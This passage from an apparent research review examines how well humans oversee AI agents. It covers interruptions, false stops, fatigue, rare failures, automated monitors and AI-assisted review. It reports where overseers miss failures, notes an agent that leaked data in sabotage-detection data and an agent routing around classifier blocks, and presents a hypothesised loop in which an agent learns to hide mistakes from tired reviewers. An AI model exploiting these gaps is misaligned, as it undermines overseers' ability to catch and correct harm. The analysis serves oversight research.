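Longer turns could explain the whole increase. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a prompt from a novice typically sets off about 5 actions and one from an expert about 12. If every action were equally likely to provoke an interruption, and 5% of five-action turns were interrupted, almost 12% of 12-action turns would be. So an experienced user who interrupts 9% of turns might be interrupting less often per action than a beginner. The comparison is rough, because "expert" in the later study means someone who knows the subject of the task, whether or not they have used Claude Code much.

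The later study also offers some evidence that more knowledgeable users have better judgment. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions failed with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% of everyone else's. Some novices may be giving up on runs that a more knowledgeable person would have rescued. But their sessions may also have been in a worse state by then, and giving up on a session isn't the same as interrupting a turn.

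Interruption rates also depend on how well the agent performs. Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. In *SWE-Together*, simulated users corrected better-performing agents less. If interruptions fall after a model upgrade, a company can't tell from that number alone whether the agent has improved or its staff have stopped monitoring it.

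### Predicting when people will interrupt

If interruptions depended only on the agent's behaviour, a program given the same screen as the user should be able to predict them. Guo and colleagues tested this on CowCorpus, their dataset of 400 browsing runs. They excluded the most hands-off of the four user groups, whose runs contained no interventions.

The best trained model correctly classified 85.3% of the 251 test steps. A rule that always predicted "no intervention" did equally well, because people had stepped in at only 37 steps. The model predicted 8 of those 37 and raised 8 false alarms, for a d′ of about 1.0. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, predicted up to 21 but raised 74 false alarms, for a d′ of about 0.6. Training on the recordings therefore helped, but less than the reported improvement of 61 to 63 percentage points suggests, because that figure compares the trained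 models with untrained versions that wrongly predicted an intervention at most steps.

People differ in how often and why they intervene, which is part of the difficulty. Those who tended to take over and finish the task themselves intervened at 8% of steps, and those who alternated with the agent intervened at 12.5%. Some also intervened because of preferences they had never stated, which a program can't detect from the screen.

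Guo and colleagues then built a browsing agent that asks for help only when the model predicts an intervention. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than an earlier group had rated the ordinary version. Only four of them had used both versions, and people weren't randomly assigned, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. More fundamentally, the model learns when people interrupt rather than when they should, so even a perfect version would reproduce their false stops.

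### What a false stop costs

The most obvious harm from a false stop is lost work. The loss is usually small, since the typical turn in Claude Code lasts less than a minute. But the longest 0.1% of turns run for 45 minutes or more, and a user who halts one of those may have to explain the task again and wait for the agent to repeat much of it.

The agent may also perform worse after a false stop. As described earlier, Vasudev and colleagues tested an automated critic that badly disrupted one agent. On the same question-answering test, it barely affected another agent, whose success rate went from 70% to between 67% and 70%. The harm from a false stop therefore depends heavily on how well the agent handles interruption. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running about 50 tasks with and without intervention before deploying such a critic. Where interruption mostly does harm, they suggest letting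 runs finish and choosing among the results. A human overseer could do the same with reversible work, but not with an irreversible action such as sending an email.

Stopping a system midway can itself cause damage. In 15 of the 16 rear-end collisions, real and simulated, that Schwall and colleagues list, another vehicle ran into the Waymo car, usually while the Waymo was slowing or standing still. These were mostly ordinary stops in traffic that the operators didn't cause, but they show that a stopped system can still be at risk. Similarly, an agent stopped halfway through moving customer records may leave some in the old system and some in the new. The interruption counts from Anthropic and from Baumann and colleagues don't separate such cases from clean stops, so they can't be used to estimate how common this damage is.

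False stops also create pressure to loosen oversight or switch it off. In the first section's hypothetical example, a stricter criterion raised the overseer's catch rate from 60% to 90%. But if the extra interruptions led people to switch oversight off for more than a third of their work, the overall catch rate would fall below 60%. Anthropic similarly argues to policymakers that requiring approval for every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it sells the agent, but its users' growing use of automatic approval is consistent with it.

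### When many false stops are worth it

False stops are most worth tolerating when the harm is irreversible, because the probability of harm that justifies interrupting may then be far below 1%. At such a threshold, nearly all justified stops will prove needless. If a Waymo operator takes control 100 times to prevent one serious crash, the company loses a few minutes of automated driving. People seem to accept this reasoning for their own affairs. Participants in the study by Tang and colleagues were happy to delegate routine steps to a browsing agent but wanted to make consequential decisions themselves, especially financial ones that would be hard to reverse.

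The usual argument against tolerating false stops is that each one takes up some of the overseer's attention. The overseer has to read what the agent was doing, decide that it was fine and restart it, and can't watch anything else in the meantime. Participants in Guo and colleagues' study had to keep watching the agent even when they weren't intervening. They rated whether they had finished faster than they would have without the agent, and the average was 4.05 out of 7, which is neutral.

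How much false stops matter depends on how many actions the overseer holds to a strict threshold. An overseer who applied the strictest threshold from the first section to every action would stop about 600 of every 1,000. Volunteers took a median of 33 seconds over the prompts that stated an action's consequence, so at that rate reading 600 prompts would take five and a half hours. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, or 8 in every 1,000. Stopping only those 8 would take less than five minutes, even if every stop were false.

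This works only if someone can recognise the irreversible actions beforehand, and commands such as `npm test` can hide them. The 0.8% is also an average based on Claude's classifications. An agent that writes to customers all day would have a far higher share of irreversible actions.

Sending blocks to the agent first can also reduce the burden of false stops on users. Cursor's classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, but it returns an explanation to the agent, which can often narrow the action or choose another tool without involving the user. However, the user may never learn of a justified block, even if the agent gets around it.

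## Fatigue, rare failures and trust in reliable automation

An overseer can catch a smaller share of failures after watching for a long time (the vigilance decrement), when failures are rare (the low-prevalence effect), or when the system has worked so reliably that they no longer check it (automation complacency). Someone who supervises a good agent through a long afternoon may experience all three at once, which makes them easy to confuse, but they need different remedies. For example, a break may restore a tired overseer's attention, but it won't make failures more common. Most of the evidence predates AI agents and comes from experiments with clocks, X-ray images and simulators.

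### Attention over a long watch

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. In the test he devised and published in 1948, people watched a clock-like device whose pointer moved in single steps, and reported the occasional double step. Over time, they detected fewer double steps and took longer to report them. The sessions lasted more than two hours, and according to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*, even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive. Shorter working periods, breaks and feedback all helped, and so did amphetamines for a while.

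Researchers still disagree about what changes during a watch. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the debate to the early 1960s, when psychologists began to ask whether observers become worse at telling signals from other events (a lower d′) or just more reluctant to report one (a higher criterion). The two are hard to separate because people on watch seldom raise false alarms. Suppose an observer's true d′ stays at 3, but growing reluctance reduces the catch rate from 76% in the first half of a session to 50% in the second. Each half contains 50 harmless events, and the observer raises no false alarms. With the usual correction for a rate of zero, the false-alarm rate is about 1% in both halves, so d′ appears to fall from 3.0 to 2.3.

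Thomson, Besner and Smilek raised an objection of this kind in 2016, suggesting that the whole decline might be a change in criterion. Fraulini (2017) replied in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings* that their experiment was unsuitable for measuring such changes. Later work added another possible cause, the lapse, in which an observer briefly stops paying attention and misses the signal however clear it is. *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered replication, attributed most of the decline to lapses and a stricter criterion. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance*, which reanalyses data from 553 people on a different task, also supports this explanation.

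A reminder of what is at stake might help overseers who have become reluctant to refuse, but those whose attention lapses need a rest. Either problem could explain why the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused fell from about 17% to 5%. It's also unclear how well the clock test represents the testers' work. Performance has declined less consistently in experiments where people judge numbers or other symbols, which is closer to reading commands.

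### Rare failures

People also miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare, even if they are not tired. In a 2005 experiment with artificial luggage images, Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes a similar comparison in which observers missed about 20% of threats when 20 were spread over 40 bags, and about 40% when the same 20 were spread over 1,000.

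Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of a hospital screening service over nine months. The radiologists knew about the experiment but not which cases belonged to it. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session. According to WBUR (2011), they missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 30% in the clinic, where cancer is rare. Wolfe cautioned against treating the 30% as a measure of the hospital's usual performance.

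Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, used a task closer to live monitoring. Participants watched dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and said whether each showed a hazard that would require a driver to respond. When half the clips contained a hazard, they missed 18.2% of hazards and raised false alarms on 8.6% of the other clips. When 4% of clips contained one, they missed 39.7% and raised false alarms on 1.4%. Sensitivity hardly changed, but the criterion rose from 0.24 to 0.99. A new group missed 36.6% of hazards when 10% of clips contained one and 56.9% when 1% did, although the last figure is rough because each person saw only five hazards. Telling participants about the effect and asking them to resist it made no significant difference.

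A stricter criterion also explains the effect in other tasks. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, the criterion was 1.8 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare, while sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so 1.8 may be too high. Caruso and colleagues could also obtain usable data for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons.

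Some of this shift is sensible. By the formula in the first section, the best criterion for an observer with a d′ of about 2.4 rises by 1.3 when the hazard rate falls from 50% to 4%, no matter how bad each type of error is. The participants in the driving experiment raised theirs by only 0.75. If misses and false alarms were equally bad, they were still too willing to report hazards. But if a miss were 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion at 4% would be about −0.3, and the participants' 0.99 would be far too strict. An overseer who guards against irreversible harm should keep a low criterion even when harm is rare, and people don't seem to do this just because someone asks them to.

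The effect also depends on feedback. When Kosovicheva and colleagues stopped telling participants after each clip whether they had been right, the miss rate was 26.6% with rare hazards and 23.6% with common ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This result may not apply to overseers, because although nobody tells them after each approval whether it was correct, they also learn from what happens next. A developer who approves a command and sees nothing go wrong will probably count it as a good decision, even if the command caused a silent failure.

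Because of this effect, experiments in which half the actions are bad probably overstate how often overseers catch bad actions in ordinary work. If the volunteers who saw the shortest prompts in the study by Hossain and colleagues had shifted their criterion as much as the people watching road clips did, their catch rate would have dropped from 45% to about 20%. The tasks differ, so this is only a rough illustration.

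The effect of rarity on detection is also hard to counteract. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. Of these, only occasional short periods of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

### Steadily reliable automation

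An overseer may also stop looking because the system has been handling the job. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), 24 adults operated a simple flight simulation. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel supply by hand, while software monitored four gauges and corrected any faults. When the software missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge's displaced pointer and press a key.

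Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For half the participants, the software missed the same number of faults in every block, either 2 or 7. For the others, it alternated between 2 and 7, so both groups had the same number of faults to catch on average. The groups' detection rates didn't differ significantly in the first block, but they did in every later block. After the fourth block, participants with variable software were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while the detection rate of those with constant software stayed low. In the last 20 minutes, the software stopped working altogether. Participants used to constant software improved, but they never caught up with the others.

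These participants were able to see the faults, because Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, report that people caught failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, regardless of how reliable the software was. Complacency appeared when they had other work. "Complacency" may be a harsh word for it, because the experimenters had told participants to focus on the other two tasks while also supervising the software, and someone with three tasks has good reason to spend less time on the one that seems to need the least attention.

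Within the constant group, it made no significant difference whether the software missed 2 faults or 7. This suggests that the software's consistency matters more than how well it performs, and that the rarity of failures can't account for the result. However, the experiment divided only 24 people among four conditions and did not test software that almost never fails. The effect may also not be universal, since an earlier air traffic control simulation found no evidence that a computer aid makes people less alert or less efficient at catching the failures it misses.

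A developer who writes code while an agent works in another window resembles the participants who had three jobs. If the agent has handled a dozen similar tasks well, checking the next one will seem a poor use of time. Agents can also fail unexpectedly when a task changes slightly, which might keep some overseers alert, but no experiment has varied an agent's consistency in this way.

### Better agents and worse overseers

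In a 1983 paper, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness of the situation decline, so the operator is least prepared when it matters most. Applied to agents, this means that as an agent improves and fails less often, its overseer gets worse at catching the failures that remain.

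Whether more failures get through depends on both rates:

missed failures = number of actions × base rate × miss rate

The results from the driving experiments can be converted into missed hazards per 1,000 clips:

| Share of clips with a hazard | Miss rate | Hazards | Missed hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.2% | 500 | 91 |
| 10% | 36.6% | 100 | 37 |
| 4% | 39.7% | 40 | 16 |
| 1% | 56.9% | 10 | 6 |

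The miss rate more than tripled from the top row to the bottom, but hazards became 50 times rarer, so far fewer got through. The number of missed hazards falls whenever the base rate drops by a larger factor than the miss rate rises.

If an agent's failure rate drops by a larger percentage than the overseer's original catch rate, missed failures must fall, even if the overseer then catches nothing. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of failures, so they would miss fewer with any agent that failed at least 14% less often. An overseer who originally catches 90% of failures could miss more after the agent improves. For example, if the agent's failure rate fell from 1% to 0.5% while the overseer's miss rate rose from 10% to 30%, missed failures would increase from 1 to 1.5 per 1,000 actions.

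Such a steep rise in misses is plausible. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* covers data from a game in which players screen bags for 78 illegal items. Players spotted items 92% of the time if they appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of the time if they appeared in less than 0.15%. At these rates, over 10,000 bags, players would miss an item that appeared 100 times on about 8 occasions, and one that appeared 14 times on about 10, so they would miss the second item more often even though it is seven times rarer. These are averages for different items, though, and the rarest may also have been the hardest to recognise, so they don't show what happens when a single source of failures becomes rarer.

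The calculation also assumes that the amount of work stays the same, but people give a more reliable agent more to do. If the failure rate fell from 10% to 1% and the miss rate rose as it did in the driving experiment, a sixfold increase in the agent's workload would cancel nearly all of the benefit. The remaining failures could also be more serious. If a new model no longer makes the small mistakes that users easily notice but still occasionally deletes the wrong database, fewer missed failures may not mean less harm.

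### Monitors that decide what people see

Many developers now use an automated monitor to choose which actions a person reviews. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 actions are harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 5% of acceptable ones. It then flags 9 harmful actions and about 50 acceptable ones, so roughly 15% of flagged actions are harmful. Only one of the 941 unflagged actions is harmful, so the overseer has almost no reason to check those, but good reason to check the flagged ones.

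Psychologists distinguish compliance, which means responding when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which means not checking while it is silent. False alarms reduce compliance. When most alarms are false, people respond slowly or ignore them, and designers often cause this by forgetting how rare the problem is when they set the alarm's threshold. People tend to rely on a monitor that seems to catch everything, so they don't notice its misses. Participants in Parasuraman's flight simulation faced this situation because they had to catch the faults that an automated monitor missed while its light showed "OK".

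Dixon, Wickens and McCarley compared false alarms with misses in a 2007 experiment. Automation that often raised false alarms harmed performance more than automation that often missed problems. Frequent false alarms made people less inclined to respond to alarms and to trust silence, while frequent misses seemed to affect only their trust in silence. Overseers who notice a monitor's misses may therefore start checking for themselves, but they can't react to misses that nobody discovers.

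A good monitor can leave an overseer worse off, and measuring the monitor alone would not reveal this. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of harmful actions, and an overseer would catch 60% without it. If the overseer now reads only flagged actions, they must catch two-thirds of the harmful ones among these to do as well as before. That should be achievable, because there are far fewer actions to read and a much larger share of them are harmful. But if false alarms have taught the overseer to dismiss half the flags unread, and they catch 80% of the harmful actions they do read, their overall catch rate falls to 36%.

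### Several agents at once

People are also tempted to run several agents at once when the agents are reliable. Robotics researchers call the number of machines one person can handle the "fan-out", and estimate it from how long a machine can work unattended and how much time it then needs from the person. If each agent works for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, an overseer can attend to five others while the first one works, for a total of six.

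This estimate suits agents that stop and wait when they need help, but it is of little use for agents that fail without stopping. Suppose an overseer catches 60% of harmful actions while watching one agent, then divides their attention equally among four. If each harmful action is visible only briefly, the catch rate falls to 15%. If each agent takes one harmful action an hour, the number missed rises from 0.4 to 3.4 an hour. A reversible mistake that stays visible until the overseer's next visit does less damage, because the overseer finds it late rather than missing it.

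In another experiment from Parasuraman and colleagues' 1992 report, participants did two of three flight tasks by hand while software did the third and occasionally made errors. Afterwards they reported noticing 50% of the errors when the software was steering, 40% when it was monitoring the gauges and 25% when it was managing the fuel. Each group had only six people, and they had to remember the errors until the end of a block, so they may have noticed more than they reported. The ranking is still plausible, since fuel management was the most complex task and its errors were just delays in switching off a pump. Running several coding agents differs from flying a simulator, but an overseer busy with one agent is also likely to miss a subtle failure by another.

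### Oversight as a limited capacity

If reviewing tires people, asking them to review more can let more harm through. Turan explored this with a simulated reviewer rather than human participants. An automated guard scored 125 actions by a coding agent for risk and referred those above a threshold to the reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action until it reached a set capacity. Each further review then reduced its chance of catching one by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the chance fell to that minimum by the 65th review.

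Raising the threshold spares the reviewer but lets the guard approve more dangerous actions by itself. Lowering it exhausts the reviewer. In the simulation, the fewest dangerous actions got through somewhere in between:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to refer | Danger let through at best share | Danger let through if everything is referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
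| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows directly from the assumption that the reviewer tires. The percentages also depend on the test set. Turan had labelled 83 of the 125 actions, or 66%, as needing approval or a block, which is close to the best shares in the table. For an agent that is harmless 99% of the time, the best share of actions to refer to the reviewer would presumably be much lower.

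Real reviewers differ from Turan's simulated one in other ways. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even at the start of a session, whereas the simulated reviewer starts out perfect. It also never recovers during a quiet spell and isn't affected by how rare danger is. The model therefore leaves out one benefit of referring fewer harmless actions, which is that people catch more of the dangerous ones when danger is less rare.

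Whatever the exact numbers, an extra prompt is worthwhile only if the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the harm the reviewer later misses because of the added fatigue. A prompt about a routine command can fail this test even though it takes only a few seconds to answer. To set a limit on prompts, however, a developer would need to know how quickly actual reviewers tire, which Turan's model can't show.

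### Losing the skills that oversight needs

Overseers recover from tiredness more easily than from lost skill. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent does the work, the person gets less practice at weighing evidence, questioning assumptions and understanding the task, all of which they need to judge whether the agent did it well. People who learn a job with an agent from the start may never acquire these abilities.

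Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired or unskilled overseers approve work that sounds confident and is easy to skim. If developers then use those approvals to train the agent, it may learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans, which make careless approval even easier. An agent that learned which failures its overseers tend to overlook could also hide its mistakes. They present the loop as a risk and don't show that it has happened.

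The evidence that using AI erodes oversight skills is suggestive but mostly indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on declining skill and critical thinking among users of automation, an early study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and developers' accounts of losing concentration. Writing an essay with a chatbot differs from supervising an agent, and a difference in brain activity during a task doesn't establish a lasting loss of ability. Mitchell and colleagues also cite shortcuts that Dhanorkar and colleagues documented in interviews with developers, such as treating passing tests as proof of correct code. But the interviews took place at one point in time, so they can't show whether the developers used to check more carefully.

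Other evidence on whether automation erodes skill is mixed. In the Python study by Dissanayake and colleagues, better programmers fixed more of the silent defects, so a loss of skill would probably lower the catch rate. But programmers with more experience of AI agents did no worse than the others, which counts against the idea that using agents had eroded their skills. In the 1992 flight experiment, people who resumed a task by hand after ten minutes of automation showed no lasting loss of performance, but ten minutes is too short to rule out a decline over months or years.

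Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise, often while following a plan with many steps. Agents are also changing faster than people can get used to them. This is a good reason to doubt that adaptation alone will solve the problem, but it doesn't show that overseers are losing skills they once had. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same overseers for months and compare them with similar people who still did some of the work by hand.

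Some of the remedies they propose make sense even without that evidence. Breaks, shorter shifts and rotation between tasks address tiredness, and Mackworth's results support at least the first two. Regular work without the agent is meant to preserve skill, and it would also give overseers a better idea of what a correct result looks like, though it uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. Another proposal is to track whether reviewers approve faster as they tire, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers might use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know they are being timed could also learn to wait before pressing "approve" without reading any more carefully.

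## Explanations and AI assistance for the overseer

Developers can try to make the overseer's judgments easier by having the agent explain what it did or by providing an AI assistant. In the main experiments from 2026, people with explanations or assistance often became more confident, or more inclined to agree with the AI, without catching more of its errors. In principle, a good explanation should raise d′ in signal detection terms, because an overseer who can see where a number came from may notice that it came from the wrong place.

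### Reading an agent's record

An agent that browses the web usually displays a trace, a running record of its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes three Microsoft studies of how well people find errors using these traces. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI or reviewed its work. Magentic-UI is a browsing agent that lets its user edit the plan, take over the browser and approve important actions.

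In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The easiest, putting a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket, went wrong in one of nine attempts. A harder task was to work out how much a family of four would save at the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Many participants found the trace long and repetitive, and some doubted the agent's work but decided not to check it. One said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website.

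The researchers then tried three shorter displays. Participants looked at finished runs and judged whether each answer was correct, with the full trace still available beside the display. The first display was a flowchart of the agent's main actions in order. The second explained the answer in a short text with citations linked to screenshots. The third listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside those the agent had met. It also listed the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family would bring no guests.

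| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 min |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 4.9 min |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9.0 min |

The evidence that the list is the best display is weak. The percentages for wrong answers appear to come from 23 judgements per display, so 39% and 65% mean 9 and 15 correct judgements. Each display also had its own three tasks, and the errors in the list's tasks may have been easier to find.

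With the list, participants also spent the most time on wrong answers and went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Some complained that the list gave them little sense of how the agent had worked. This may have helped, because it led them to check the trace themselves.

For the third study, the researchers built the list into the trace, so that clicking a requirement showed the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard one. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

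| | Standard interface | New interface | g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time when participants recognised a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Accuracy on all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The intervals are wide, and even the gain in speed could be due to chance. The underlying counts, which can be worked out from the averages, are less encouraging than the 77% figure. Participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the catch rate was 54% both times. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that participants had rejected with the standard interface.

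The rise in confidence could matter more than the time saved. With the standard interface, participants' average confidence was 5.0 when they accepted a right answer and 3.6 when they accepted a wrong one. A company could have used this difference to decide which approvals to check again. With the new interface, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8, so confidence no longer helped identify wrong approvals. The people who missed silent defects in Python code were similarly confident, but here a display meant to help with checking seems to have caused the misplaced confidence.

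### Why a reasonable process is weak evidence

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, the most common reason they gave was that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable". People understandably judge each other's work this way too, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still get one step wrong. In the aquarium task, a flowchart would show the agent looking up the passes, looking up the tickets and comparing the totals, whether it had found the child's price or guessed it.

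As an invented example, suppose the process looks reasonable in 95% of runs that end with a right answer and 90% of runs that end with a wrong one. The likelihood ratio for error is then 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. If 20% of all answers are wrong, seeing a reasonable process lowers the probability of error only to 19%. An overseer who treats the process as proof is relying on evidence that is roughly this weak.

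An unreasonable process is much more informative, because with the same numbers it doubles the odds that the answer is wrong. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the agent was supposed to find reviews by people with children but never checked whether the reviewers had any. A flowchart can therefore help an overseer catch a bad plan, but it does little to show when the agent has carried out a good plan badly.

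The list of requirements had a similar weakness. The researchers prepared it by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement was ticked whenever the agent reported meeting it, even if it had not. A product that generates such lists automatically from the agent's trace would work in much the same way. The researchers suspect that the ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence.

Displays based on the agent's actions also tend to leave out what it didn't do. In one task, the agent had to collect every tuna appetizer from a recipe site, but it often failed to scroll down to a section that contained some of them. A list of its actions would show no mistake. Several participants asked for displays that show which sources the agent never opened and what it searched for but didn't find. In the third study, every participant thought the agent hadn't been thorough enough on at least one task.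 One pointed out that a user can check the facts on the screen but not whether the search was complete.

More detail can even make a mistake harder to notice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated apartment prices with help from a simple statistical model. Some participants saw only the model's prediction, while others saw the same prediction along with the model's formula, which showed how much each feature added to the price.

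The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who saw the formula could in principle have worked this out, but they corrected the price less than those who didn't see it. The researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with lower prices. For a less unusual apartment, with two bathrooms, seeing the formula made no significant difference to how far participants departed from the model's prediction.

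Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a note pointing out that the apartment had an unusual layout, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula nearly disappeared. An agent's trace is far more complex than an apartment-pricing formula, so the distraction is unlikely to be smaller for people overseeing agents. But the result also shows that a sentence directing attention to the right place can help more than a full account of how the system works.

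### When the user's standard changes

An explanation can show whether an agent's result matches the user's request only if the request specifies what counts as a correct result. Participants in the Microsoft studies often hadn't decided this. Some added items to their order after seeing the menu, and others changed the format they wanted once they had the results. One noticed that the agent had found five of the six tuna recipes and accepted the list as "probably good enough".

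The aquarium task seemed to have a single correct answer, but ticket prices differed from day to day. Of the three participants who noticed this, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one weekend prices. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington state, whose residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

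This is a good argument for displaying assumptions, which participants praised in both studies that included them. An agent that asked about every small choice would annoy the user, and the user can't foresee them all, but a list lets the user object afterwards. It also changes what the overseer is checking, because only the user knows whether some assumptions are correct, such as whether the family lives in Washington. The child's price has a right answer, so presenting a guess at it as an assumption could make an error look like a matter of preference.

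### An AI assistant for the overseer

Developers can also give the overseer a second AI model to help judge the first one's work. In the largest test so far, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited online. The 3,957 questions came from eight sets, with tasks such as checking facts, spotting deception, deciding whether a household robot should carry out a plan, and finding sabotage in records of an agent's work. The researchers took the most common answer among three people for each question and kind of assistance.

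Some people worked without help. Others received up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short reason, and chose between them or gave their own. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence so that people wouldn't automatically pick its top-ranked answer.

A third group worked through subtasks, a method meant to use human effort only where the model was unsure. Gemini 3 Flash divided the question into smaller ones and answered each several times. When its answers mostly agreed, the researchers counted it as confident, and the person saw the answer most of them gave filled in and could change it. The person answered the remaining subtasks. Gemini then either divided the unresolved parts further or put together a final answer for the person to review.

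Overall accuracy barely moved. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. But people had become much more likely to be right when the model was right and wrong when it was wrong. The table shows roughly how many of every 1,000 questions they answered correctly, as worked out from the published rates:

| | Without help | With that model's help |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right (653 questions) | 498 | 546 |
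| Sonnet wrong (347 questions) | 127 | 71 |
| Gemini right (634 questions) | 493 | 566 |
| Gemini wrong (366 questions) | 132 | 80 |

On questions that Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with it. On those that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. People with help therefore corrected about 40% fewer of the models' errors. This is a serious loss if the person is there to catch what a model misses. An automated monitor can already handle the cases the model gets right, so the human adds to the catch rate only in the cases it gets wrong.

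The two sets about agents gave different results. One asked whether a household robot should carry out a plan or refuse it, which resembles an approval prompt. People recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. With help, they also became more accurate on safe plans, so part of the drop may reflect a greater willingness to let the robot proceed rather than a loss of judgement.

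The other set contained records of agents that might have been secretly working on a harmful side task. Accuracy was 61% without help, 66% with candidate answers and 72% with subtasks, so assistance may have been useful here. A single unaided person averaged 56%. However, the set had just 106 records, and some of the official answers are doubtful. In one record where people seemed to have wrongly followed the model's verdict of "suspicious", Shi and colleagues found that the agent had in fact leaked data. The official answer was apparently based on whether the sabotage had succeeded, not whether the agent had attempted it.

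These comparisons are observational, because Shi and colleagues gathered the judgements for each kind of assistance in separate studies and can't show that they assigned people at random. For the robot plans, only 11 people made all the unaided judgements, against 21 and 43 for the two kinds of assistance, so a few unusually careful people could account for the 89.7%. But differences in skill can't easily explain the overall pattern. Less able people should do worse whether or not the model is right, but people with assistance did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong.

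The researchers defined "wrong" by the answer each model gave when tested alone, which wasn't always the advice people saw. On two of the sets, the tested models could search the web but the assistants couldn't. On one of these, a set of factual questions, candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26 points. An assistant with web search might have lowered it less.

### How people came to share the model's errors

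Offering people several answers seldom helped them spot a bad one, though that was its purpose. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, people choosing from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time in a set about deception and 16% of the time in a set about which of two replies a user preferred. They didn't know which candidate was Sonnet's top one, but Sonnet had written the reasons, and those for its top candidate were probably more persuasive.

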